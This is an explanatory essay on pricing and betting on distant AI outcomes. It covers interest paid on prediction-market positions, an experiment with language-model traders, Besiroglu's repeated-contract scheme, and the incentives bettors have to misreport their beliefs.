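Antweiler proposed that the market operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio, with returns suited to each trader's attitude to risk. A similar but simple approach would be for traders to stake index fund shares instead of dollars, with the winner receiving both sides' shares and whatever they have earned. For bets on AI, though, the payout may then again be worth more in one outcome than in the other. If AI's arrival doubled share prices, someone who gave it only a 33% chance could sensibly stake half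 the pot on it.

The platforms take a simpler approach and pay a rate close to that of a savings account. Kalshi began in October 2024 by paying 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. By early December 2026 it was paying 3.50%, a rate it can change at any time. Only users in the United States and its territories with an average monthly balance of at least $250, including positions, can earn the interest. Any open position in Kalshi's prediction markets qualifies, including a contract on AI.

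Polymarket was paying 4.00% interest in March 2026, but only on positions in 13 political questions, such as the 2028 US presidential election and whether Xi Jinping would leave office before 2027. None was about AI. The company pays this from its own funds and can change the rate or cap the total. The brokerage Interactive Brokers advertises 3.13% on the market value of its event contracts, which it calls forecast contracts.

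These rates are below the 4.85% that ten-year US government bonds yielded in late November 2026, but they make a large difference. For the earlier contract at $0.20 with five years to run, someone who could earn 5% elsewhere would need a credence above 26% to buy Yes without interest, and no credence would justify buying No. If positions earn 3.50% a year, and traders reinvest that interest at 5% while the price stays at $0.20, Yes buyers need a credence above 22% and No buyers need one below 13%. The no-trade region shrinks from about 26 points to about 8.

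Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts stay closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as we would expect if interest reduces the discount. The two platforms also differ in their users, fees and rules, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the price gap is due to interest.

Paying interest on only some contracts could make others worse. A trader who holds equal amounts of Yes and No in one of Polymarket's chosen questions is sure to get the money back and earns 4% in the meantime. Gebele and Matthes point out that this trader may want a higher return before buying contracts that don't earn that interest, which would include contracts on AI if Polymarket's list of chosen questions stays political. They didn't yet see a clear effect like this in the data.

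Polymarket can also release money early when a question has several possible answers and only one can be right. Suppose the answers are A, B and C. Someone who holds No on A and No on B will win at least one of the two contracts, and will win both if the answer is C. Polymarket can therefore exchange the pair for $1 now and a Yes contract on C. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts on such questions trade closer to $1, especially when there are many possible answers. A question about the year AI first passes some test could use this design, with each year as a separate answer.

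Manifold, a betting site that uses a play currency called mana, offers loans instead of interest. According to *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, it lends traders 1% of the stake they still have locked up each day, and they repay the total when the bet resolves. The post calculates that for someone who discounts the future by 1% a day, a fair 100-mana bet that resolves in a week is worth −6.8 mana without loans and −6.6 with them. Interest of 1% a day would bring it to −0.07. The post concludes that loans help only a little and can never bring the value of a fair bet up to zero for someone who discounts the future, because the trader always pays first and borrows later.

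The second conclusion is correct, but loans help much more with long bets than the one-week example suggests. Loans return about 97% of a trader's stake within a year. For someone who discounts by 5% a year, a fair bet of 100 mana that resolves in five years is worth about −21.6 mana without loans and only −1.3 with them. A real-money platform would find such loans harder to offer, because some borrowers would lose their bets and fail to repay.

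The post also recommends paying a higher interest rate to small accounts, for instance 30% a year to people with less than 10,000 mana and 3% to those with more than a million. Manifold could do this because it creates the currency. A platform that pays interest on the market value of positions has to stop people from pushing up a price just before the interest is calculated and selling just afterwards. Polymarket makes this harder by checking positions at a random moment each hour.

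### An experiment with simulated traders

Maresca noted in February 2026 that Kalshi and Polymarket had introduced interest so recently that no market lasting longer than a year and a half had yet opened and resolved under it. He therefore ran an experiment with language models as traders. Each session had ten traders, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. He told five of them they had a high tolerance for risk and the other five that they had a medium one.

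The event had a true probability of either 5% or 95%, where Antweiler's model predicts a large distortion. The traders didn't know which, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with the true probability. They then traded for ten rounds and divided their remaining cash between a safe investment and a riskier one. In half the sessions the event was four days away, so these investments earned almost nothing. In the other half it was two years away, and the safe investment returned 8% while the riskier one returned 20% on average. Maresca ran each version with and without interest on positions, paid at the same rate as the safe investment, which made four conditions of 100 sessions each.

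| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Total trading per session | $135,239 | $120,057 | $143,590 | $157,395 |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.3 cents |

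Without interest, the longer wait increased the average error by 0.72 points, whereas Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model to fit the experiment predicted a bias of about 6 points. Traders kept only 17% of their wealth in two-year contracts, which suggests that a few willing traders can keep a price fairly accurate even when most of the money is held elsewhere. Paying interest raised that share to 62% and removed 0.60 of the 0.72 points, or about 83%. It did much less to narrow the gap between buying and selling prices, so trading in distant contracts remained more expensive.

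The effect on participation is much more certain than the effect on accuracy. The 0.60-point improvement has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the true share removed could be well below 83%. The result also depends on how one measures the price. Maresca used the last trade, but when he used the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers, the long wait added only 0.40 points to the final error, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The wait still significantly raised the average error over all ten rounds.

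The simulated traders were told about a two-year period but didn't live through it, so they couldn't run short of money, grow impatient or find a better use for their stake halfway through. They were also given their information, so the experiment can't show whether paying interest would lead people to research a distant question more carefully. Earlier work that Maresca cites found language models more rational than people in trading experiments. He considers this an advantage for testing the opportunity cost, which affects rational traders too. But the Intrade data suggest that gamblers and people who trade to send a message may matter most in distant markets, and this experiment left them out.

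It also left out cautious traders, because models told to have a low tolerance for risk rarely bought contracts in trial runs. The interest rate matched the safe return, whereas Kalshi's is now more than a percentage point below the yield on ten-year government bonds. Maresca calculated the interest once, from prices at the end of trading, so no trader had to hold a position for two years while its price fell.

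### What interest leaves unsolved

Interest at the rate of a savings account doesn't fully compensate people who would otherwise invest in stocks. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, written in 2024 by a developer of another play-money site, estimated that over ten years a trader at Interactive Brokers would need an edge of about 20% to match traditional investments. The best forecasters may give up even more. Page and Clemen consider a trader who expects to make 2% on each trade and could earn over 10% from five consecutive trades. Tying up money in a one-year contract is expensive for that trader, even if the contract pays interest. Intrade paid a bank's rate on balances above $20,000, but its long-term prices were still biased.

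Interest on a position also varies with its price. Maresca gives the example of someone who buys 1,000 contracts at $0.50, after which the price drops to $0.25. At 3.50%, their interest falls from $17.50 a year to $8.75. This is fair in one sense, because they could now sell for only $250 and so have only that much locked up. But they couldn't have relied on earning $17.50 a year when they decided to buy. This uncertainty matters most to people who expect others to disagree with them for years before events prove them right. In the meantime, traders on the popular side earn most of the interest.

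Paying interest also doesn't make a contract resolve sooner. Nobody can use a contract that resolves in 2034 to find out before then whether their forecasting methods work. Someone who researches the question well can profit earlier, but only if other traders come to agree with them and the price moves. For someone who thinks money will be useless if they win, the only benefit of interest is the small payments they receive while they wait.

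### Reading the price of a distant AI contract

In 2023 Manifold's price implied about a 30% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, according to the same developer. Ignoring loans, someone certain that humanity would survive could pay 70 mana for No and receive 100 a little over six years later, a return of about 5.8% a year. If they could make more by betting on other questions, they had no reason to correct the price. Yes buyers could never collect, even if they were right, so they were presumably having fun, making a point or hoping to resell. The price was therefore weak evidence of what either side believed.

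Such prices are especially hard to interpret in play-money markets, but real-money markets on distant events have often had too little trading to be a better guide. The developer cites a Kalshi market resolving in 2030 that had attracted only a few thousand in trades and standing offers.

Readers can still calculate how much of a price could be due to the wait. In December 2026, a contract on AI that resolves at the start of 2030 has just over three years left. If money elsewhere earns 5% a year and the contract pays no interest, someone certain that the event won't happen would buy No only if Yes costs at least $0.14. Yes could therefore trade at $0.14 even if every No buyer thought the event had no chance of happening. With interest at Kalshi's current rate, this minimum falls to about $0.05. The same price is therefore stronger evidence that traders take the event seriously when the platform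 pays interest.

The distortion also shrinks as the deadline approaches. At a discount rate of 5% a year, with no interest paid on stakes, the minimum is $0.22 with five years left and $0.05 with one year left. If a price fell with the minimum, observers might think traders had become less confident of rapid AI progress when none of them had changed their mind. The effect may be somewhat stronger for contracts on whether something will happen by a certain date, because Yes buyers may be paid early if it happens early, while No buyers always have to wait for the deadline.

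Sudden price changes are easier to interpret than price levels, because the cost of waiting changes little from one day to the next. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* followed a Polymarket contract on whether the AI company Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026. The price fell from $0.90 to $0.76 after officials labelled the company a "supply chain risk", then recovered to $0.83. Even if traders had to wait a full year and could earn 5% elsewhere, a price of $0.83 would mean that Yes buyers put the probability above about 87% and No buyers put it below about 82%. The wait could therefore make the probability implied by the price uncertain by a few points, but it couldn't explain a sudden 14-point fall.

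## Besiroglu's repeated contracts, step by step

Unlike traders in a prediction market, two people who bet privately usually can't sell their positions, because nobody quotes a price for their bet. Besiroglu's procedure lets them produce a price themselves by reporting their current beliefs every few years.

### The procedure

*Tamay's Shortform* presents the idea as a rough description. It works as follows:

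1. Two people bet on a distant claim at agreed odds, under a contract or on good faith.
2. After a fixed period, each reports a current credence to an intermediary they both trust, who announces the two figures at the same time. The period was five years in the original note and two years in the 2022 offer.
3. Either person may then end the bet. Money changes hands according to the gap between the original odds and the average of the two reports.
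4. Each must also accept follow-up bets at the credence they have just reported, or at some function of it.
5. They review the follow-up bets in the same way after another period, and continue until the claim resolves or they settle.

The intermediary announces both figures together, so neither person can adjust a report after seeing the other's. The follow-up bets are meant to keep the reports honest, since someone who reports 30% has to be ready to bet at 30%. Besiroglu told commenters that each person would have to take either side of a follow-up bet, but only against the original opponent. He wrote that having to accept bets from everyone "seems like quite the commitment".

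Under the two-year version, a bet made in April 2022 with a deadline of January 2026 would have had one review, in April 2024. A bet running to January 2030 would have had three, in 2024, 2026 and 2028.

### How much changes hands

Besiroglu described the payment in words, but a simple formula fits them. Suppose the bet is a contract that pays $N if the claim comes true, p is its starting price, and m is the average of the two reports. When the bet ends early, the person who bet on the claim receives

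N × (m − p)

from the other person, or pays that amount if it is negative. This is the profit from buying the contract at p and selling it at m. The formula also covers an ordinary resolution. If the claim comes true, m is replaced by 1 and the bettor wins N(1 − p). If it turns out false, m is replaced by 0 and the bettor loses Np.

If a believer and a sceptic each risk $500 in an even bet, N is $1,000 and p is 0.50. Five years later, the sceptic reports 0.30 and the believer reports 0.80. The average is 0.55, so the sceptic pays the believer $1,000 × (0.55 − 0.50) = $50.

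The sceptic would owe that $50 even if neither person's credence had changed in the five years, because the starting price was 20 points from the sceptic's credence and 30 points from the believer's. The payment therefore doesn't prove that anything happened in that time. A commenter, MichaelStJules, objected that money could change hands in this way without anyone changing their beliefs. Besiroglu answered that the person with the more favourable odds expects to earn more in any bet. That is true, but in an ordinary bet that person still has to be right to collect, whereas here the believer can collect $50 for negotiating a good starting price. If both had honestly reported their credences at the start and used the average, 0.55, as the opening price, neither would have owed anything unless their beliefs changed.

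### A second round, and the outcome

Suppose the two settle the $50 and renew the bet with the same $1,000 payout at a new price of 0.55. Over the next five years, the evidence persuades the sceptic, who now reports 0.70, while the believer still reports 0.80. The average is now 0.75, so the sceptic pays another $1,000 × (0.75 − 0.55) = $200. They could stop there, with the believer $250 ahead, or renew again at 0.75 and wait until the question resolves in year 12.

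| | Sceptic's report | Believer's report | Settlement value | Paid to the believer | Believer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | $50 | $50 |
| Year 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | $200 | $250 |
| Year 12, if the claim is true | – | – | 1 | $250 | $500 |
| Year 12, if the claim is false | – | – | 0 | −$750 | −$500 |

The totals are the same as in the original bet. Each round starts at the price where the previous one ended, so the averages in between cancel out:

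N(m₁ − p) + N(m₂ − m₁) + N(1 − m₂) = N(1 − p)

As long as the two keep renewing at the average and for the full payout, the reports affect the timing of the payments but not their net total.

Smaller renewals change this. Besiroglu asked only that follow-up bets be "a non-trivial fraction of the existing bets", with a range of sizes agreed in advance. If each renewal paid out $200 instead of $1,000, the believer would receive $50 in year 5, $40 in year 10 and $50 when the claim came true, or $140 in total. If the claim turned out false, the believer would lose $60 overall. The two would have started with a bet in which each could win or lose $500, and settled most of it based on what they both thought in year 5.

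### What the wording leaves open

In the note, Besiroglu writes that either bettor may "unanimously" back out, but probably meant "unilaterally", since one person can't act unanimously. If both bettors had to agree, the one who would have to pay could block the settlement.

The note also refers to the average of the "odds", though elsewhere it uses odds and credences as if they were the same. If the two averaged their odds, the payment would depend on whether they stated them for or against the claim. A credence of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 3 to 7 in favour, or about 0.43, and a credence of 0.80 to odds of 4. Their average is about 2.21, which converts to a probability of 0.69, and the sceptic would owe $189. If the two stated the same beliefs as odds against the claim, the average would convert to a probability of 0.44 in favour, and the believer would owe $64. Averaging credences gives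 a payment of $50 either way.

Besiroglu's summary of the rule, that the bettor who was "closer to the consensus" gets paid, can't be taken literally either, because two current reports are always equally far from their own average. The summary makes sense only if it means that a bettor gets paid when the average falls on their side of the original price.

He also left open how follow-up bets would be priced, writing only "some function of" the reported credences. In one simple version, each person could demand a bet of the same size at the other's figure. The believer would buy a $500 contract at 0.30, the sceptic's figure, and the sceptic would make the believer buy another at 0.80, the believer's own figure. The believer would then have paid $150 + $400 = $550 for $1,000 of contracts, the same as in a single renewal at 0.55. The renewals in the table therefore follow one natural reading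 of the rule.

Besiroglu's proposal is less clear about whether follow-up bets replace the original bet or add to it. If nobody ends the original and each review adds a bet half the original's size, the two bettors would have $2,000 of contracts open after two reviews instead of $1,000. The proposal is also unclear about whether someone who ends the original bet must still accept follow-up bets. If ending the bet removed that obligation, someone who planned to leave could exaggerate without risk.

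Finally, the original note describes a bet that continues unless someone ends it, while Barnett and Besiroglu offered "a series of repeated 2-year contracts". The important difference is that the second wording suggests every contract would settle after two years, whether or not anyone wanted to leave.

### When a bettor would want to leave

After the first pair of reports, the believer values the original bet at $1,000 × (0.80 − 0.50) = $300 but would receive only $50 by settling. The sceptic values the other side at $1,000 × (0.50 − 0.30) = $200 and would have to pay $50 to settle. Each would give up $250 of expected profit by settling. Even if the believer discounts at 15% a year and expects to wait another five years, the $300 is worth about $149 today, which is still more than $50, so neither has a financial reason to settle.

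In the seventeenth century Pascal worked out how to divide the pot when a game stops early, by giving each player a share equal to their chance of winning. This works if the players agree on the chances. Here the believer would claim $800 of the $1,000 pot and the sceptic $700, which is $500 more than the pot holds. Settling at the average of their estimates gives each person $250 less than they claim, so both think they have been underpaid.

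Settling costs each person half the gap between their credences, multiplied by N. Once the sceptic has moved to 0.70, the gap is ten points and settling costs each of them $50. If the pair never renewed and the original bet at 0.50 is still open in year 10, the believer can take $250 now or keep a bet with an expected profit of $300. With five more years to wait, a believer who discounts at more than about 3.7% a year should take the $250. The right to leave without the other's consent matters most in this case, because the sceptic would rather carry on and expect to lose $200 later than pay $250 now.

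The exit is therefore most useful to people who used to disagree. Besiroglu expected most pairs to agree before the claim resolved, because the duty to accept follow-up bets gives both people a reason to form accurate beliefs, and they can avoid more bets by agreeing. A commenter called Dagon argued that people who bet against each other often think the other is irrational or weighs the evidence wrongly, and saw little reason for an opponent to get closer to the truth about something nobody can test for years. If Dagon is right, people would rarely use an optional exit on the questions that divide them most sharply. Contracts that settle automatically would still pay something, but the payment would be small if neither person had changed their mind.

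### How much of the problem this solves

The procedure brings the first payment forward, but the value of that payment depends on what the bettor expects the opponent to believe by then. The earlier bettor had a credence of 65% in an even $500 bet and a discount rate of 15%, so the expected profit was worth $49 if paid after eight years and $113 if paid after two. A consistent bettor expects their own credence to still be 65%, on average, in two years, since otherwise they should change it now. If the opponent stays at 35%, the expected average of the two credences is 50% and the expected payment is zero. Settling the whole bet after two years is better than waiting eight only if the bettor expects the opponent to have reached at least about 48% by then.

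So an early payment rewards someone for being right in a way their opponent comes to recognise. If new evidence is likely to arrive soon and persuade both sides, this is a stronger incentive to research the evidence than a payoff in eight years. It gives little incentive to someone who expects to be ignored until the last moment.

The reviews also give bettors more feedback. Someone who makes five eight-year bets over a working life sees five outcomes, and two-year contracts would add fifteen reviews. At each review, the bettor learns how an informed opponent has responded to the same events. But both could be wrong, and their reports will also converge if they are drifting towards the same false belief.

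Repeated contracts may help most when the bet is on AI that could make money much less useful. Barnett and Besiroglu offered them as a partial remedy for this problem. Suppose the claim in the table is "AGI will arrive", and a dollar is worth a tenth as much to the believer afterwards. Under the original bet, the $500 winnings would be worth only $50 to the believer. With repeated contracts, the believer receives $250 before AGI arrives and another $250 afterwards, which is worth $25, for a total value of $275. But if the sceptic had reported 0.30 right up to the end, the believer would have received only $50 beforehand, and the total would have been worth $95. The believer does worst when a sudden breakthrough surprises the sceptic, because most of the money then arrives after it has lost most of its value.

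The procedure doesn't remove the opportunity cost of stakes that both people hand over at the start. Maresca gives the example of a trader who pays $0.50 for a contract she thinks has a 60% chance of paying. Over five years, a bond yielding 4% a year would turn the $0.50 into $0.61. If the contract settled after five years, the average report would be 0.60 even if her opponent had come to agree with her completely, and she would get back a cent less than from the bond. With two-year contracts, the bond would reach only $0.54, so full agreement by the first review would leave her ahead. But if the stake stays in place for the next round, the lost return keeps growing.

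### How it differs from selling, futures and separate bets

Someone who holds shares on Polymarket can sell them at the best price on offer, or name a price and wait for a buyer. The buyer takes over the position, the money backing the contract stays in place, and the people on the other side don't need to agree. When one of Besiroglu's bettors leaves, the bet ends for both, at a price that depends on the opponent's reported credence. The bettor who leaves doesn't have to find a buyer, which could take a long time for a private bet on dishwashing robots. But only the follow-up bets back the opponent's reported credence, whereas a market buyer pays the price they offer.

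Futures markets are closer to the repeated version. Cox, Ingersoll and Ross (1981) compare futures contracts with forward contracts in *The Relation Between Forward Prices and Futures Prices*. In a forward contract, two parties agree now on the price of a later purchase, and no money changes hands until the end. A futures contract leads to the same purchase, but whenever the price changes, the losing party immediately pays the other the full change, so the gain or loss arrives in instalments. An ordinary long bet resembles a forward contract, and the renewed bet in the table resembles a futures contract that settles every five years.

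Futures traders, unlike Besiroglu's bettors, have a market price to settle against. According to CME Group's *Mark-to-Market*, the exchange sets one settlement price a day for everyone who holds a given contract. For corn, staff base it on trading in the minute before 1:15 p.m. in Chicago. Losers pay winners daily, and a trader whose account falls below the required level must add money or risk having the position closed. In Besiroglu's scheme, a losing bettor could owe five years of losses at once.

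Paying in instalments can also affect what a bet is worth. Cox, Ingersoll and Ross show that forward and futures prices are equal when interest rates are constant. If the futures price tends to rise when bond prices fall, it will be higher than the forward price, because the buyer receives gains when interest rates are higher and can reinvest them. Bets on AI may fit this pattern if news of faster progress raises both interest rates and people's credences. A believer could then pay a slightly higher starting price for repeated contracts than for one long bet.

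Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, propose applying the futures model to predictions about the middle of the century, with regular scoring and positions that people can sell. When a futures contract expires, its price has to match the price of the actual goods, and traders can profit from correcting any gap. The main weakness they identify is that a prediction about 2050 has no such check on its price before then, so noise and sentiment may dominate. Two bettors have the same problem because they have only each other to correct them.

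The closest parallel is probably the break clause in some swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments over many years. A break clause lets a party end the swap on preset dates by settling its current value. Banks use these clauses, often at five-year intervals, to limit how long they depend on the other side's ability to pay, according to *Banks tout break clauses as capital mitigant*. In *Bilateral Credit Valuation Adjustment of an Optional Early Termination Clause*, Giada and Nordio (2012) find that if both parties have this right and value the swap in the same way, one of them will always use it, because any reason for one to stay is a reason for the other to leave. Bettors who disagree about the chances can both want to stay, as the believer and the sceptic did in year 5.

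Swaps offer a precedent for averaging. Under ISDA's 2002 Master Agreement, a standard contract from the swap industry's trade association, some events that affect both parties, such as certain tax changes, can end a swap early. Each party then works out what the swap was worth to it, and the one with the lower figure pays half the difference. For the bet in year 5, the believer's figure would be $300 and the sceptic's $200, so the sceptic would pay $50, as in Besiroglu's rule. But each party to a swap has to show its calculations, including any market data it used, and there is usually much less market data on whether AI will transform the economy in fifteen years.

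Dagon's alternative was to find the points the disagreement depends on and bet on those that will resolve soon. These bets pay out on facts instead of opinions, so neither person has to trust the other's report. But each new bet needs its own terms, and the payments don't add up to a bet on the original claim. Someone could win every bet on exam scores and still be wrong about when AI will transform the economy. Repeated contracts keep the same claim and resolution rules throughout.

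## Whether the bettors would report their beliefs honestly

With repeated contracts, every payment before the last depends on what the two bettors say they believe. The follow-up bets keep the bettors honest only under narrow conditions, and may have to be larger than the original bet.

### The gain from exaggerating

Under the payment formula N × (m − p), where N is the contract's payout and m is the average of the two reports, a believer who raises their report by d raises m by d/2 and collects Nd/2 more. In the earlier $1,000 contract, the believer honestly reported 80% and the sceptic 30%, so the sceptic paid $50. If the believer reports 100% instead, the sceptic pays $150. The sceptic can gain in the same way by reporting a lower figure.

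If nothing discourages the two bettors from exaggerating, one will report 100% and the other 0%, and the average will be 50% whatever they believe. In a bet that started at even odds, no money then changes hands. The 3:1 version of the offer by Barnett and Besiroglu started at a price of $0.75, which the 50% average would lower to $0.50. A taker risking $1,500 to win $500 would therefore owe $2,000 × 0.25 = $500 at the first review, even if both sides privately thought the taker was going to win.

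Averaging creates the opposite temptation when people use it to set the opening odds. In an example from *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*, Artem thinks rain is 80% likely and Baani thinks it is 60% likely. At the average of 70%, Artem risks $10 to win $4.29. If he waits for Baani's figure and then claims to believe 65%, the average falls to 62.5% and he risks the same $10 to win $6. A believer who settles a contract and renews it in full at the same average wants a high average for the settlement and a low one for the renewal, so the two temptations cancel out.

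Changing the formula for the early payment wouldn't help if the payment still depended only on the two reports. As long as the believer's guess about the sceptic's report doesn't depend on the believer's own credence, the same report is most profitable for a believer with 60% credence as for one with 90%, so it can't be honest for both. Rewarding honesty requires some of the money to depend on whether the claim comes true, which is the purpose of the follow-up bets.

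### How large the follow-up bet has to be

Besiroglu didn't calculate how large the follow-up bets should be, so the following calculation isn't his. It rests on some simplifying assumptions. Each contract settles at the review, and each bettor must then accept a new contract that pays $F if the claim is true. The price equals the credence that bettor reported, and their opponent chooses who buys and who sells. Both bettors care only about their expected profit, don't discount the future, and don't change their minds when they hear the other's report.

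Let the believer's true credence be q and their report b, and suppose they know that the sceptic has a lower credence, a. If b is above a, the sceptic thinks the new contract is overpriced and sells it to the believer, who expects to make F(q − b) on it. Leaving out amounts the believer can't affect, the total is

Nb/2 + F(q − b).

Raising the report by d therefore gains the believer Nd/2 and costs them Fd. If F is less than N/2, the believer should report 100%. If F is more than N/2, they should lower the report until it is just above a. They should not go below a, because the sceptic would then buy, and the believer would have to sell a contract for less than they think it is worth. If F is exactly N/2, an honest report is as profitable as any other report above a, but no more so.

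The believer can also demand a bet at the sceptic's reported figure, but the value of that bet doesn't depend on what the believer reports. The table shows the believer's expected total from the early payment and the follow-up bet at their own figure.

| Believer's report | F = $200 | F = $500 | F = $800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | −$97 | $50 | $197 |
| 80% (honest) | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 100% | $110 | $50 | −$10 |

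A follow-up bet smaller than half the original therefore makes it profitable to exaggerate, while a larger one makes it profitable for the believer to sound like the sceptic. If the follow-up bets are large and both people misreport in this way, the believer reports about 31% and the sceptic about 79%. The reports still average 55%, so the sceptic pays the right amount, but anyone reading them would think the two people had swapped opinions.

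Bettors can still profit from lying when settlement is optional. Once the sceptic in the earlier example has moved to 70%, an honest believer can leave the original contract with $250 or wait for an expected $300. A believer who reports 100% and leaves gets $350. Subtracting an expected loss of $40 on a $200 follow-up contract leaves $310, which is still more than either honest option.

### When neither knows what the other thinks

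The believer may be unsure what the opponent now thinks. Let G(x) be the probability that the opponent's credence is below x. The opponent sells to the believer with probability G(b) and buys from the believer otherwise, so the believer's total becomes

Nb/2 + F(q − b)(2G(b) − 1).

For the honest report to be the best one, a small change in either direction must bring no gain. Setting the derivative to zero at b = q gives

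N/2 = F(2G(q) − 1).

The right size for the follow-up bet therefore depends on the believer's own credence, which the procedure is meant to find out. Suppose N is $1,000 and the opponent's credence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. A believer whose credence is 80% will report it honestly if F is about $833. The required F is $625 at 90% and $2,500 at 60%. No size works at 50% or below, because the opponent is at least as likely to buy as to sell, and the follow-up bet doesn't penalize a slightly higher report.

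The next table gives the most profitable report for each combination.

| True credence | F = $200 | F = $500 | F = $833 | F = $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 80% | 70% | 61% |
| 80% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 71% |
| 90% | 100% | 95% | 85% | 76% |

With follow-up bets of $500 or more, a higher credence at least leads to a higher report. Someone who knew what the believer assumed about the opponent could work out the credence from the report, but the intermediary probably wouldn't know that.

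### The penalty also arrives late

So far the early payment and the loss on the follow-up bet have counted equally, but the payment arrives at the review and the loss arrives when the claim resolves. Discounting therefore weakens the penalty for exaggerating, just as it weakened the original bet. In the running example, the first review is in year 5 and the claim resolves in year 12. If the believer discounts at 5% a year and knows the sceptic's credence, F has to exceed $704 instead of $500 to make exaggeration unprofitable. At 15%, it has to exceed $1,330, which is more than the original contract.

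Renewing the whole contract at the average doesn't avoid this. Each ten points of exaggeration bring the believer $50 at the review and cost $50 at the end, which amounts to an interest-free loan from the sceptic. At a discount rate of 15%, repaying the $50 seven years later costs the believer only about $19, valued at the time of the review.

The penalty is weaker still if the claim is that AGI will arrive. Suppose the believer is 80% confident and would value a dollar a tenth as much afterwards. A dollar of penalty keeps its full value only in the 20% of cases where AGI doesn't arrive, so on average it counts for 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28 cents. For a sceptic who puts the chance at 30% and expects the same drop in the value of money, it counts for 73 cents. The believer therefore has more to gain by exaggerating.

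The two could settle the follow-up bet at the next review instead. That brings the penalty forward, but the new contract's value then depends on the next pair of reports and not directly on the outcome. If the believer expects the two to report 80% and 30% again, the contract will settle at the average, 0.55. A believer who honestly reports 80% buys it at 0.80 and loses 25 cents per dollar of payout. The believer would break even by reporting 55%, so the follow-up bet tests how well the believer can forecast the next average.

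### Buy–sell clauses between business partners

Business partners have a similar problem when they fall out and one must buy the other's share. Many partnership contracts have a buy–sell clause, also called a Texas shoot-out, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. The rule seems to force an honest price, since the other partner can buy if the price is too low or sell if it is too high.

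Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, noted that the first partner generally won't name the price they think is right. de Frutos and Kittsteiner (2006), in *Efficient Partnership Dissolution Under Buy-Sell Clauses*, set out the reason, following a 1992 result by the economist McAfee. Suppose each partner owns half, the proposer values the whole business at v and names a price p for it, and F(p) is here the probability that the other partner values it at less than p. The proposer's expected payoff is

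(v − p)F(p) + p/2.

A proposer whose valuation is exactly the median names it honestly as the price. Proposers who value the business more than that will probably buy, so they name a price below their own valuation, while those who value it less will probably sell, so they name a price above theirs. If valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, someone who values the business at $80,000 should name $65,000, and someone who values it at $20,000 should name $35,000.

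If we replace valuations with credences, this becomes the problem of choosing a report for the follow-up bet alone, without the early payment. *A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2007) treats a bet as an asset, the right to a prize if some event happens, which each person values according to the probability they assign to the event. The paper proves that arranging certain bets between people with private beliefs is equivalent to dissolving a partnership efficiently.

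They study bets on an outcome that one of the two bettors can manipulate. For instance, a retailer promises to pay a supplier a penalty if the season's order falls short, and may then avoid the penalty by ordering more than it needs. Such a bet works only if its stakes don't exceed the cost of manipulating the outcome. An early settlement on reported credences is a bet of this kind. Changing a report is free, so any cost has to come from the follow-up bet.

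One version of the buy-sell clause does produce honest prices. In the model of de Frutos and Kittsteiner, partners prefer choosing to proposing, so they bid for the right to choose, and whoever drops out first names the price. Partners with very high or very low valuations bid the most, so the one who drops out learns that the other's valuation is more extreme, but not whether it is higher or lower. Since buying and selling look equally likely to the proposer, they have no reason to set the price above or below their own valuation.

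By contrast, when two people have bet against each other for years, the believer knows almost for certain that the sceptic will want to sell. Even if the sceptic were equally likely to buy or sell, the early payment would still tempt the believer to exaggerate.

Besiroglu's procedure avoids one difficulty with these clauses, which is deciding who must name a price first, because both people must report at the same time. De Frutos and Kittsteiner cite a case in which two partners went to court in Ontario over this question. Comcast UK and Telewest, which each owned half of a London cable franchise, settled it by negotiation in 1998. Comcast's side named a price of about £428 million the following year, and Telewest chose to buy.

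### How people behave in practice

People don't always misreport when they have an incentive to. Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal (2012), in *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory*, found that many participants stated their true valuations, especially under the buy–sell clause, which standard theory doesn't easily explain.

Caution may be part of the explanation, because a partner who names their true valuation can't lose, whichever side the other takes. Bauch and Riedel (2024), in *The Texas Shoot-Out under Knightian uncertainty*, show that a proposer who dislikes not knowing the odds will be honest over a middle range of valuations. The same reasoning can help Besiroglu's scheme. If the believer judges each report by the worst side the opponent could choose, the total becomes Nb/2 − F|b − q|, and honesty is strictly best whenever F is more than N/2. But such caution makes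 little sense when the believer already knows which side the sceptic will choose.

*Dissolving an ambiguous partnership* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2023) reports an experiment with an asset much like a bet, which paid €20 or nothing depending on the colour of a marble drawn from a bag with an unknown mix. The 220 participants used a buy–sell clause, an auction and free negotiation to decide which partner got the asset. The clause and the auction each gave it to the partner who valued it more in no more than two thirds of cases, though this lost only 15% to 17% of the possible gains. Free negotiation did worse, with 32% of pairs failing to agree.

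Unlike these laboratory participants, bettors in Besiroglu's scheme could collect money immediately by naming a higher number. That temptation is much easier to notice than the reasons for shading a price, so people may be less honest in the scheme than in the laboratory.

### Stubborn opponents, lopsided odds and bets elsewhere

Several of these worries came up in the discussion below Besiroglu's original note, where Dagon doubted that stubborn opponents would converge and argued that any scheme would fail if it relied on "true odds" that differ from the odds in people's actual wagers. The duty to accept follow-up bets may not make such opponents converge, because a believer at 80% and a sceptic at 30% would each welcome more bets. If both report honestly, the believer expects to break even on the contract at 0.80 and to make half of F on the one at 0.30. The sceptic expects to make the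 same amount overall. The duty pushes people towards agreement only if they dislike the risk or have lost confidence in their view. People who want to avoid more bets can also agree on a figure that neither of them believes.

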